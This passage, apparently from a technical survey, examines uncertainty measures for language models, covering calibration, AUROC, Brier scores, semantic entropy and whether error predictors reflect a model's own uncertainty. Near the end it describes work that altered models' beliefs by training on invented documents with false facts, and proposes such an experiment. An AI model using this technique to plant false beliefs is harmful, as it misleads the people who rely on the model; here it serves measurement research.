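Measured entropies above zero are imprecise as well. For the model with the 80% main answer, the most common results are 0.50 (30% of runs), 0.33 (27%) and 0.61 (20%). The average is about 0.44, slightly below the true value, because small samples tend to miss alternatives. If another question has a main answer with a 90% share, ten samples of each will rank the two questions in the wrong order about 16% of the time and tie them about 21%. Such mistakes lower the AUROC a little, but it can easily still be good over hundreds of questions.

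The sampling temperature also changes the result, even though the model's underlying probabilities stay the same. If the two answers differ in a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. An 80–20 split becomes roughly 94–6, and ten samples then all agree in 55% of runs instead of 11%.

More samples reduce the error but take more compute. Token probabilities, where available, can help without extra compute. If the different wordings of an answer in the samples have a combined probability of 0.97 at temperature 1, the model gives an answer with that meaning at least 97% of the time. Ten matching answers alone could not establish this.

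## Studies of calibration

Reading an uncertainty score as a probability requires evidence of calibration, which AUROC cannot provide. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that work on semantic entropy has mostly tested discrimination and neglected calibration. Studies that do test calibration disagree with each other less than AUROC benchmarks do, but their results depend heavily on how the model was trained and which questions it answers.

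### From nats to a probability

A semantic entropy of 0.90 nats is not a probability that an answer is correct, so it can't be compared with the observed frequency of correct answers. Calibration is undefined for semantic entropy until someone maps it to a probability.

The most common map is Platt scaling, for which *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* gives the formula

p = σ(As + B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

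The logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−(As + B))) can convert an uncertainty score s into a probability that the answer is correct. A researcher chooses A and B to make the correctness labels of a held-out set of answers as probable as possible. Suppose the score is entropy and the fit gives A = −2 and B = 1.5. An entropy of 0 then becomes an 82% chance of being right, 0.90 becomes 43%, and 2.30 becomes 4%. These percentages depend on the labels used in the fit, so an entropy of 0, where all ten sampled answers match, might mean 95% on an easy dataset and 60% on a hard one.

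Isotonic regression fits the best step function that never reverses the order of the scores. Histogram binning groups the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared these methods with Platt scaling on three kinds of confidence, including one based on grouping answers by meaning. Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons, and isotonic regression was unstable with few labelled answers.

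Platt scaling normally does not change AUROC. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) fitted it to stated confidence for 22 pairs of model and task, and the map preserved the order every time. A filter that refuses the least confident fifth of answers would therefore refuse the same answers after scaling. Scaling does give the user a probability to compare with a cut-off based on costs.

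The share of samples in the largest meaning group can be treated as a probability without conversion. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the model's confidence in its most common answer is 60%, and a researcher can check whether answers with that confidence are right 60% of the time. If they aren't, the shares need correcting too, and *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) does this with isotonic regression.

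Drawing only a few samples inflates the most common answer's share. When a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average, and 56% of fifty. This may be one reason Lamb and colleagues found that calibration improved as they drew more samples, while AUROC hardly changed. Most of the improvement in calibration came by about ten samples.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

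Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual summary. A researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, typically ten of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. A bin with 20% of the answers, an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.60 adds 0.05 to the error.

The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, also depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. For a model with overall accuracy m, it splits into three parts:

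Brier score = reliability − resolution + m(1 − m).

Reliability is the average squared gap between each confidence and the share of correct answers at that confidence, so lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and m, the overall share of correct answers, so higher is better.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right. It gets half of one set of 50 right and 90% of the other 50. Three programs assign confidence to the answers:

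| Confidence in the two sets | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.8 and 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

ECE can't tell the program that always answers 0.7 from the one that separates the two sets. AUROC can't tell the calibrated program from the overconfident one. The Brier score distinguishes all three, and it puts the overconfident program last, behind a program that never looks at the answers. (Resolution is not the same thing as AUROC. If the program swapped 0.5 and 0.9, resolution would stay at 0.04 while AUROC fell to 0.26.)

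*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) separated calibration from ranking to find out why some models forecast badly. Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.077 to 0.102 for four models without task-specific training, and by at most 0.007 for three models with it. Ranking barely changed. Poor calibration therefore explained most of the gap between the two groups, but not all of it. After scaling, the best model with task-specific training still had a Brier score of 0.171, against 0.200 for Claude Opus 5.

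A model's confidence values can be far from its actual accuracy. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters got 13.79% of mathematics problems right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.77 and a Brier score of 0.73. Giving every answer a confidence of 13.79% would have produced a Brier score of about 0.12.

### Does accuracy fall as entropy rises?

In *Uncertainty in Language Models*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) called a measure rank-calibrated if answers with higher uncertainty are less accurate on average. This property is weaker than calibration and can be checked before fitting a map from uncertainty scores to probabilities of correctness. They wanted a test for measures with incompatible ranges, since semantic entropy exceeded 100 in their implementation while other measures stayed between 0 and 1.

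Huang and colleagues' test sorts the answers by uncertainty into bins of equal size and ranks the bins twice, by average uncertainty and by average correctness. The rank-calibration error is the average gap between the two ranks, as a fraction of the full range. It is 0 if average correctness falls from each bin to the next as uncertainty rises, and would be about a third for a measure unrelated to correctness. Huang and colleagues proved that, when answers are simply right or wrong, a measure can be converted to a calibrated probability without reordering the answers only if it is rank-calibrated.

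For example, if answers with low, medium and high entropy are right 90%, 40% and 60% of the time, with 100 answers in each group, the AUROC is 0.64. No order-preserving map can give the medium group a lower probability than the high group. Histogram binning assigns the groups probabilities of 90%, 40% and 60%, which reorders the last two and raises the AUROC to 0.74.

For Llama 2 Chat's answers at temperature 1, graded by ROUGE-L, semantic entropy had an error of 0.05 on TriviaQA, 0.07 on Google queries and 0.21 on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages. Sequence probability had its highest error on Google queries, at 0.21, compared with 0.02 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on SQuAD. For GPT-3.5, histogram binning reduced semantic entropy's error from 0.06 to 0.03 on TriviaQA and from 0.10 to 0.04 on SQuAD.

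Accuracy often falls as semantic entropy rises, but not on every dataset. The test doesn't account for how far accuracy falls, so a measure whose bins fell steadily from 71% to 69% accuracy would get a perfect score despite being almost useless.

### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) report the most informative result in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and checked whether the most common meaning was right as often as its share of the samples implied. They ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

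Base models were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This is surprising because they were trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, with no explicit objective for meaning or confidence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Suppose that on some questions a model's largest group has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of every wording in that group would then improve the model's predictions of text. Training optimizes these predictions, so it should already have removed the error if the adjustment is easy to learn. The adjustment is easy to learn only if the model represents how likely each meaning is before it writes the first word.

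The paper proves that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvement of this kind left to make. It conjectures that training finds the easy improvements, and supports this with partial proofs and an experiment. The experiment trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration error was low where the add-on succeeded.

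The explanation also predicts where calibration should fail. Many models trained further to follow instructions were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the base model and a version trained on example responses were better calibrated than a version trained further on preferences between responses. Models were also miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step, since a model can't predict its final answer before working it out. Base models that reasoned this way were underconfident. On school word problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up well below 100% of the samples.

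Most of the AUROC evidence for semantic entropy comes from instruction-tuned models, including all of the evidence in the *Nature* study. For those models, we can't assume without checking that an answer given in 90% of samples has a 90% chance of being right. Even base models may not be calibrated on every dataset. Nakkiran and colleagues expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, because a model trained on human text may repeat a common misconception in most samples.

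Lamb and colleagues tried to correct the calibration of three instruction-tuned models by fitting a single sampling temperature on a calibration set. This generally improved both calibration and AUROC. Platt scaling normally can't improve AUROC because it only rescales a finished score, whereas a new temperature changes the samples used to compute the score. The table gives the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy for Qwen2.5 7B.

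| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Google queries | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

The *Nature* study used a temperature of 1, and the 2023 study used 0.5. On SQuAD, the unadjusted models were already well calibrated, yet semantic entropy separated correct from incorrect answers only slightly better than chance.

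### Proxy failure

Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, argue that most uncertainty measures describe a model's behaviour and are only proxies for correctness. They call it proxy failure when the link breaks. If I is the mutual information between score and correctness, meaning how much one reveals about the other, and m is the model's accuracy, they prove that

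|AUROC − 1/2| ≤ √( I / (2m(1 − m)) ).

With an accuracy of 50% and 0.005 nats of information, for example, the AUROC must lie between 0.40 and 0.60.

Their remedy is a small neural network that takes a single raw score and learns from labelled answers to output a probability of correctness. They tested ten measures on five models. These are the results for semantic entropy on TriviaQA:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
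|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

The fall in ECE is less impressive than it looks because raw entropy isn't a probability, so the "before" values partly depend on how the researchers converted it to a number between 0 and 1.

An order-preserving map could not have produced the rise in AUROC, so the network must have reordered the scores, as in the example with three groups, or reversed them. Reversal explains the most striking result in the paper. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the AUROC of a measure based on Gemma's internal states went from 0.18 to 0.82, which is what flipping the measure's sign would have given.

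Neither change helps if the original score carries no information, as Srey and colleagues acknowledge. It's also odd that semantic entropy was near chance on TriviaQA before correction, since Lamb and colleagues got at least 0.75 there with Qwen2.5. The models differ, but the implementations may differ too, and an unusually weak version of the measure would leave more room for improvement.

### When nearly every answer gets top confidence

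Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 TriviaQA questions and had them state their confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and analysis. On average, the models gave 91.7% of their answers a confidence of 95 or more, although they got only 59% to 76% right. Their AUROCs were still between 0.53 and 0.68.

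Confidence scores can have an AUROC of 0.59 even when about 93% of a model's answers get full confidence. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. It gives the same lower confidence to 2% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, and full confidence to the rest. The AUROC is then 1/2 + (0.20 − 0.02)/2, or 0.59.

Cacioli concludes that the stated confidence is invalid for judging individual answers and that no rescaling could fix it. This is right about rescaling for the answers with the top score, since rescaling would change all their scores by the same amount. In this example, it could lower their confidence from 100% to about 74%, which would make them calibrated but no easier to tell apart. The score still has some use as a filter, though. About four in five of the answers below the top score would be wrong, so refusing them would remove a fifth of the errors while losing few correct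 answers.

Asking for a category such as "almost certain" didn't help. Five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right, evidently because the prompt disrupted their answers. Cacioli used one short prompt for each format and no random sampling. He also notes that another study found more varied confidence in a model with 27 billion parameters.

### Moving to new questions

A fitted map is more sensitive than AUROC to changes in the model's accuracy. Suppose a researcher fits a map on a dataset where the model is right 70% of the time, and the map gives some answers a probability of 80%. On a harder dataset, the model is right only 30% of the time, but the scores of right and wrong answers keep the same distributions. The AUROC stays the same, but by Bayes' rule, only 42% of the answers mapped to 80% are right. A small labelled sample from the new dataset would reveal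 the lower accuracy, and adjusting B would correct the map.

Srey and colleagues tested this with their correction on Ministral 3 8B. The table gives the ECE averaged over the ten measures.

| Labels used for the correction | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

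Corrections carried over fairly well between TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. They carried over less well between TriviaQA and PopQA, where the expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.26 is too large for the probabilities to be reliable.

Probes that predict errors from a model's internal state can also fail at ranking. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 such probes. On short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the best version of SAPLMA had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.63 when its training and test questions came from the same dataset. This fell to 0.46 after training on a mixture of other datasets and to 0.32 after training on one dataset for a different task. Sequence probability, which needs no training, scored 0.57 in all three cases, and only one probe beat it on short answers from unfamiliar datasets.

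Some of the drop comes from how answers were graded. With labels from an LLM judge, the same probe's score fell less, from 0.68 to 0.45. Stacey and colleagues also found that new probes trained on each dataset still worked on that dataset, so the internal states contained the information, but its relation to correctness differed between datasets.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* found that probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in the same domain but not consistently between domains such as factual knowledge and mathematics. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 kinds of input to probes and found that raw internal states did best on familiar datasets but lost much of their advantage on unfamiliar ones.

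*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) reports more encouraging results. It uses probes to estimate the probability that an LLM judge's verdict is right, and they outperformed verbalised confidence on most unfamiliar datasets. On RewardBench, an easier dataset, the probes underestimated this probability for several models. This error is to be expected when the mapping to probabilities was learned on harder questions.

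### Passing the test without information

Recalibration can push a weak measure towards giving every answer the same probability, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Those probabilities are well calibrated but do not separate right answers from wrong ones. After Srey and colleagues recalibrated P(True) for Gemma 2 9B on SciQ, its ECE was only 0.03, but its AUROC was 0.48, no better than chance.

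In another experiment, they corrupted half of the training labels, which leaves no information in the labels if corrupting one means flipping it. On TriviaQA, the average ECE for Ministral still fell from 0.27 to 0.04, lower than the 0.10 they got with clean labels. A network trained on random labels would learn to predict about 50% every time, which gives a low ECE wherever the language model is right about half the time. On PopQA, the ECE stayed at 0.30, presumably because accuracy there was far from 50%.

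Calibration is also a property of a group of answers. Suppose a model is right on 95% of science questions and 45% of history questions, and answers equal numbers of each. A program that assigns every answer a 70% chance of being right is calibrated over the whole set, although 70% is too low for science and too high for history. Testing each subject separately would reveal this, but each subject is still a group of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it has no frequency of correctness to compare with 70%.

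The labels come from the same markers as in AUROC tests, and here even random marking errors bias the estimated probabilities. If a marker rejects one in ten right answers, a group that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 72% of the time, and the fitted map will output 72%. A worse marker can make the probabilities meaningless. A map fitted to the ROUGE labels in *The Illusion of Progress* would give Mistral's answers an average probability of about 8%, while one fitted to the LLM judge's labels would give the same answers about 39%. Each map could pass a calibration test that used its own marker's labels.

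## Whether predicting errors makes a number a measure of uncertainty

The strongest of the four claims is that a measure reports how uncertain the model itself is. The usual argument for it is that the score must reflect the model's uncertainty because wrong answers get higher scores than right ones. This draws a conclusion about the state of the model from evidence about whether its answers are true. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* acknowledges this gap, noting that uncertainty itself has no ground truth.

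### Good predictors that measure something else

A number can predict a model's errors without measuring its uncertainty. Suppose a teacher who has never used a language model rates trivia questions by difficulty. Models tend to fail on obscure questions, so the ratings would probably predict errors fairly well, as the question-only baselines did. But the ratings would stay the same if someone retrained or replaced the model. A measure of a model's uncertainty should change when that uncertainty changes, even if the question stays the same, and AUROC does not test for this.

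Scores computed from a model's own output can have the same weakness. *U-Space* (2026) compared uncertainty measures on academic questions, mathematics and trivia, and found that several did well largely because they tracked how much the model wrote. A model may write more when a question is harder, but it may also write more for other reasons, such as being told to be thorough.

Predicting errors is therefore not sufficient for measuring uncertainty, and it is not necessary either. Suppose a model learns the wrong populations of 100 towns from an inaccurate almanac and partly memorizes the lengths of 100 rivers from a reliable book. Its credence is 0.99 in each of its answers about the towns, all of which are wrong, and 0.6 in each of its answers about the rivers, 60 of which are right.

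A measure that reported these credences exactly would have an AUROC of only 0.14. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In 6,000 of them, the right answer is about a river, the wrong one is about a town, and the wrong one has the higher confidence. The other 2,400 pairs are ties. Reversing every score would raise the AUROC to 0.86, but the reversed scores would misreport the model's state.

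Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that developers control a model's training data, so they could in principle give it terrible beliefs. Experiments suggest that this is not hard. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that training models on invented documents containing false facts changed the models' beliefs, even when every document opened with a warning that its contents were false. Such warnings weakened the effect only for the most outlandish facts.

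### A joint test of the measure and the model

AUROC depends both on how accurately the measure reads the model's state and on how well that state fits the truth. Suppose a model is either sure or unsure of each answer. It is sure of a share k of its right answers and unsure of the same share k of its wrong ones. The measure reads either state correctly with probability r, and its mistakes are random. Then

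AUROC = 1/2 + 2(k − 1/2)(r − 1/2).

An AUROC of 0.75 could come from a perfect measure (r = 1) of a model whose certainty fits the truth only moderately well (k = 0.75), or from a mediocre measure (r = 0.75) of a model that is sure exactly when it is right (k = 1). Values of about 0.85 for both k and r would give nearly the same AUROC. An AUROC of 0.5 means that k or r is at chance, but does not show which.

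A high AUROC seems more informative if the score predicts errors only through the model's state, as the formula assumes. In that case, if neither k nor r is worse than chance, an AUROC of 0.75 requires both to be at least 0.75. The teacher's ratings violate the assumption because they predict errors through the difficulty of the questions. A high AUROC therefore supports interpreting a score as a measure of uncertainty only if the researcher has ruled out other ways the score could predict errors.

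### Confidently wrong answers

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) studied confidently wrong answers to questions that a model can answer correctly. They chose trivia questions and Google queries that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked the same questions within a longer prompt. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, Alice and Bob are studying for a test, Alice is the smarter of the two, and the model answers as Bob. The model answered some of the questions incorrectly when they appeared in these longer prompts.

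The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

Any imperfect measure leaves some wrong answers on the certain side of the best threshold, so a range of 10% to 40% is less surprising than it may seem. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a measure with an AUROC of 0.79 leaves 28% of wrong answers there. Under the same assumption, shares of 10% and 40% correspond to AUROCs of about 0.97 and 0.64.

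It is more telling that the same questions drew confidently wrong answers under both prompts more often than noise in the measure would explain. Simhi and colleagues compared these answers for Llama on TriviaQA, using semantic entropy to measure certainty. Of the questions answered confidently but wrongly under either prompt, 17% were answered that way under both, compared with 3% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size.

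But it is unclear whether the measures failed. The model had learned the right answer, so the measures may have missed some remaining doubt. Or the longer prompt may have changed the model's state, so that it was now sure of something false and the measures were correct. With the Alice and Bob prompt, a high probability may also reflect certainty about what a weaker student would say. Simhi and colleagues also excluded errors that the model takes to be true, which are the errors a false almanac would cause. *HACK* (2025) separates these cases by classifying errors by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is.

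Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found errors that are even harder to detect. Each of the 2,925 questions in their Scientist QA test describes a scientist in a way that fits two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one out. The model must choose between the two. At a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 24% of the questions wrong. In 61% of those cases, it correctly answered two separate questions about the deciding fact.

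The researchers also tested error detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.528 |
| SeSE (entropy based on a graph of the samples) | 0.552 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.580 |
| SAPLMA (trained on internal states) | 0.657 |
| Fact-checking model with both scientists' profiles | 0.987 |

The fact-checker's near-perfect score shows that the labels were sound, so labeling errors can't explain the low scores of the three uncertainty measures. Hu and colleagues attribute those scores to the model often being confident when it is wrong. That is plausible, but an AUROC near 0.5 does not establish it. If Llama had been guessing between the two names, its entropy would have been high for right and wrong answers alike, and the AUROC would also have been about 0.5. The entropy values could distinguish these explanations, because they would be close to 0 for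 confident errors and close to ln 2, or 0.69, for even guesses.

### If usefulness is enough

One response is that this doesn't matter, because a filter that catches errors is useful whatever it measures. In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) defend putting usefulness first. They accept that a measure might accurately reflect a model's confidence in a falsehood, and that this could interest scientists, but they consider such a measure potentially useless for managing risk. They also argue that researchers have in effect already chosen usefulness by evaluating measures against correctness. On this view, a bad score on the false almanac is a legitimate mark against a measure.

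This is a good argument for building error predictors, but not for calling all of them measures of the model's uncertainty. The fact-checker was by far the best predictor in the Scientist QA test, but its score depends on whether an answer agrees with a profile. The same answer would get the same score whether the model was sure of it or had guessed.

Calling a score a measure of uncertainty matters because people draw further conclusions from the name. If a score measures the model's uncertainty, a high value suggests that the model lacks some knowledge and that teaching it the relevant facts would lower the score. The fact that a score predicts errors well doesn't support either conclusion by itself.

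Whether a number is called a measure of uncertainty also matters for honesty. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) reject, at least as a general account, the view that researchers who attribute confidence to a model mean only that they can get useful probabilities from it. They point out that many of these researchers say they want models to be honest about their own internal states. A model could give perfectly calibrated probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated speaker, and these would be useful even though they wouldn't be reports of the model's own confidence.

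### If the measures record only agreement

Chen and colleagues also argue that most uncertainty measures for language models are a form of clustering, which means sorting items into groups without knowing the right grouping. On this view, semantic entropy measures agreement among a model's answers without comparing them with facts about the world, so it misses errors that the model repeats.

Evidence from other models supports this account. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, measured how similar a model's answers were to each other and to other models' answers. In the 5% of cases where the model's own answers were most similar, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, adding disagreement between models raised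 the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This improvement does not show that the combined score measures GPT-4o's uncertainty better. Hamidieh and colleagues present disagreement between models as a sign of how far we should trust the model, which is different from how uncertain the model is. If GPT-4o is confident in a false answer that other models contradict, a user who sees the other models' answers has reason to doubt GPT-4o's, but GPT-4o may be no less confident.

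The claim that these measures record only agreement is also too strong. Repeated sampling estimates how the model's probability is spread over different meanings, which is a property of the model. It remains open whether this spread amounts to a degree of belief.

Keeling and Street take a credence to be a real mental state that helps to explain behaviour, and consider it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. In their view, a credence would have to be stored in the model's weights, whereas a user can alter the spread of the model's answers by changing the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens. They suggest avoiding this distortion by sampling at a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded. Even then, they found no known mechanism that would make the spread of answers match the model's credences.

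Nakkiran and colleagues later offered an explanation of why base models are calibrated. It provides part of such a mechanism, since it implies that a model represents how likely each meaning is before it starts generating text. However, the explanation does not cover instruction-tuned models.

Keeling and Street see a different problem with token probabilities, which is that a token is not a proposition. Suppose a model is asked whether a claim is true and gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably". The words express different degrees of confidence, and there is no obvious rule for combining those degrees with the token probabilities into a single credence. The probabilities can also change when the same question is worded differently. P(True) avoids some of these problems by offering fixed options, but its result still depends on the wording of the prompt.

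If different measures recorded the same uncertainty, their highest scores should at least go to similar questions. Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5 32B on QASC, a set of school science questions. They took the most uncertain tenth of cases under each of three measures and calculated the Jaccard similarity of each pair of sets, which is the number of cases in both sets divided by the number in either. One of the three, the graph measure, uses the similarities between sampled answers to estimate how many distinct meanings they have.

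| Measures compared | Jaccard similarity | Share of each top tenth found in both |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.080 | 15% |
| Semantic entropy and graph measure | 0.134 | 24% |
| Graph measure and P(True) | 0.224 | 37% |
| Expected by chance | 0.053 | 10% |

Noisy measures are likely to overlap little even when they track the same thing. Suppose that two measures each have a correlation of 0.7 with the model's uncertainty, that their errors are independent, and that all the values are normally distributed. Their top tenths would have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.19. The bottom row of measured values, for the graph measure and P(True), is consistent with this. But the similarity of 0.080 between semantic entropy and P(True) corresponds to a correlation of about 0.14, so at least one of them was mostly noise or mostly measured something other than the model's uncertainty.

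The figures are hard to interpret further without knowing how much each measure's top tenth changes when the test is repeated. Ties and small samples could change semantic entropy's top tenth considerably. The results come from one model and one dataset.

They also fit poorly with the idea that the measures all do the same thing. Semantic entropy and the graph measure both depend on agreement among samples, but they overlapped less with each other than the graph measure did with P(True), which is based on the model's judgment of one proposed answer. Chen and colleagues say that P(True) performs a different kind of clustering, inside the model. Their evidence is a plot in which internal states with high and low P(True) form separate groups. But the model computes the probability of "true" from its internal state, so we should expect some separation whatever that probability means.

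### Error prediction as one kind of evidence

Psychologists have long measured things they cannot observe, such as anxiety and intelligence. In a 1955 paper, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the theory of construct validity for tests of traits that no single criterion fully captures. Support for an anxiety test, for instance, comes from checking many predictions about how it relates to other tests, which groups score higher, and how scores change after treatment. If a prediction fails, the test may be bad, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may be faulty. A low AUROC can likewise result from a bad measure, a model whose certainty doesn't track whether its answers are true, or bad labels.

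On this view, predicting errors is partial evidence that a number measures uncertainty. People who know more about a subject are usually right more often when they are sure, and if models are similar, a measure of their uncertainty should usually predict errors. If a measure never did, that would need a good explanation, as in the case of the false almanac.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model represents a belief. Accuracy requires the supposed beliefs to be mostly true on questions where the model can be expected to know the answer. Coherence requires them to fit together logically and to stay the same when the wording changes. Uniformity requires the same method of reading them to work across subjects. The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on them when it produces text. Each criterion is a matter of degree. The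 criteria apply to internal representations, so they carry over to a score such as semantic entropy only by analogy.

The accuracy criterion reduces the joint-test problem by starting with questions where the model's knowledge is not in doubt. If a measure performs badly on these questions, the measure is more likely to be at fault. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy.

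An uncertainty measure could have a high AUROC on a benchmark because it tracks something other than uncertainty that coincides with errors there. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem with classifiers that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal state. The classifiers were over 80% accurate on common facts, but only 40% to 60% accurate on negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had learned something that coincided with truth in the original dataset.

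A number can also meet the use criterion without predicting errors. In an experiment from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a model judged how two sentences were logically related and then checked its own answer. For pairs in which neither sentence implied or contradicted the other, stated confidence helped to predict whether the model would endorse its answer, even after controlling for the answer's token probabilities. But among the answers it endorsed, confidence was higher for the wrong ones.

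The stated confidence was worse than useless for separating those endorsed answers, but it still correlated with what the model did next, as a report of the model's state should. This correlation doesn't show that the model *uses* its confidence. Showing that would require changing the corresponding internal state and observing whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Another model's score

If a measure captures something specific to one model, it should predict that model's errors better than a comparable score from another model does. An early study, *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023), compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities that a different, often weaker model gave to their answers. The other model's probabilities predicted errors better on nine of twelve datasets. Combining the two worked best, which suggests that the stated confidence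 still contained some information that the other model's probabilities did not.

In a more direct test, reported in *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen was better at judging both models. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it got 83.5% of the questions right, compared with 78.3% for Llama. When the predictors saw only the questions, neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own success. In one comparison, Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%.

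Those two accuracies are weak evidence that the two methods predict equally well, because Llama was right on about 78% of the questions and a program that always predicted success would do about as well. Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and without training, but AUROC would have been a better metric for this comparison.

They do report AUROCs for a predictor based on the much smaller Qwen3 8B, which they trained on the successes and failures of eight models:

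| Model whose errors are predicted | Its own P(True) | Trained Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 0.890 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.707 | 0.865 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.584 | 0.849 |

This comparison favours the trained predictor, because P(True) used no correctness labels. But it shows that a predictor can reach a high AUROC without access to the model's internal state. The trained predictor scored 0.849 for Llama 3 70B using only that model's answers and past record.

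Xiao and colleagues tested how well models judge whether an answer is or will be right. The results mainly count against treating P(True) or a trained predictor as privileged self-knowledge because of its AUROC. They don't show that Llama has no uncertainty of its own, or that semantic entropy fails to measure it. A model's answers might vary in an informative way even if the model can't judge them well, just as a person's hesitation can reveal a doubt that the person doesn't report.

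As in the label-swapping test suggested earlier, a better comparison would focus on questions where the models' results differ. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) describes a suitable design for internal states. It trains one classifier on the model's own state and another on a different model's state for the same question, and both predict whether the first model is correct. If the classifier trained on the model's own state predicted better, that would be evidence that the state contains information the question alone does not supply.

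### What would count against the interpretation

It would count against the claim that a score measures a model's uncertainty if another model's score predicted the errors just as well, even on questions where the two models' results differ. It would also count against the claim if the score changed a lot when someone reworded the question without changing its meaning, if it stopped predicting errors among answers of the same length, or if it were unrelated to what the model does when it can check an answer, revise it or decline to give one. These findings would be more direct evidence against the claim than confidently wrong answers or a low AUROC.

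Training a model on false facts would be a particularly clear way to distinguish an uncertainty measure from an error predictor. A researcher could invent facts about 200 obscure people, train a model on them as in *Believe It or Not*, and measure semantic entropy on questions about those people before and after training. Nearly all the answers would be wrong both times, at first because the model was guessing and later because it had learned falsehoods. A perfect error predictor would therefore stay high, while a measure of the model's uncertainty should fall.

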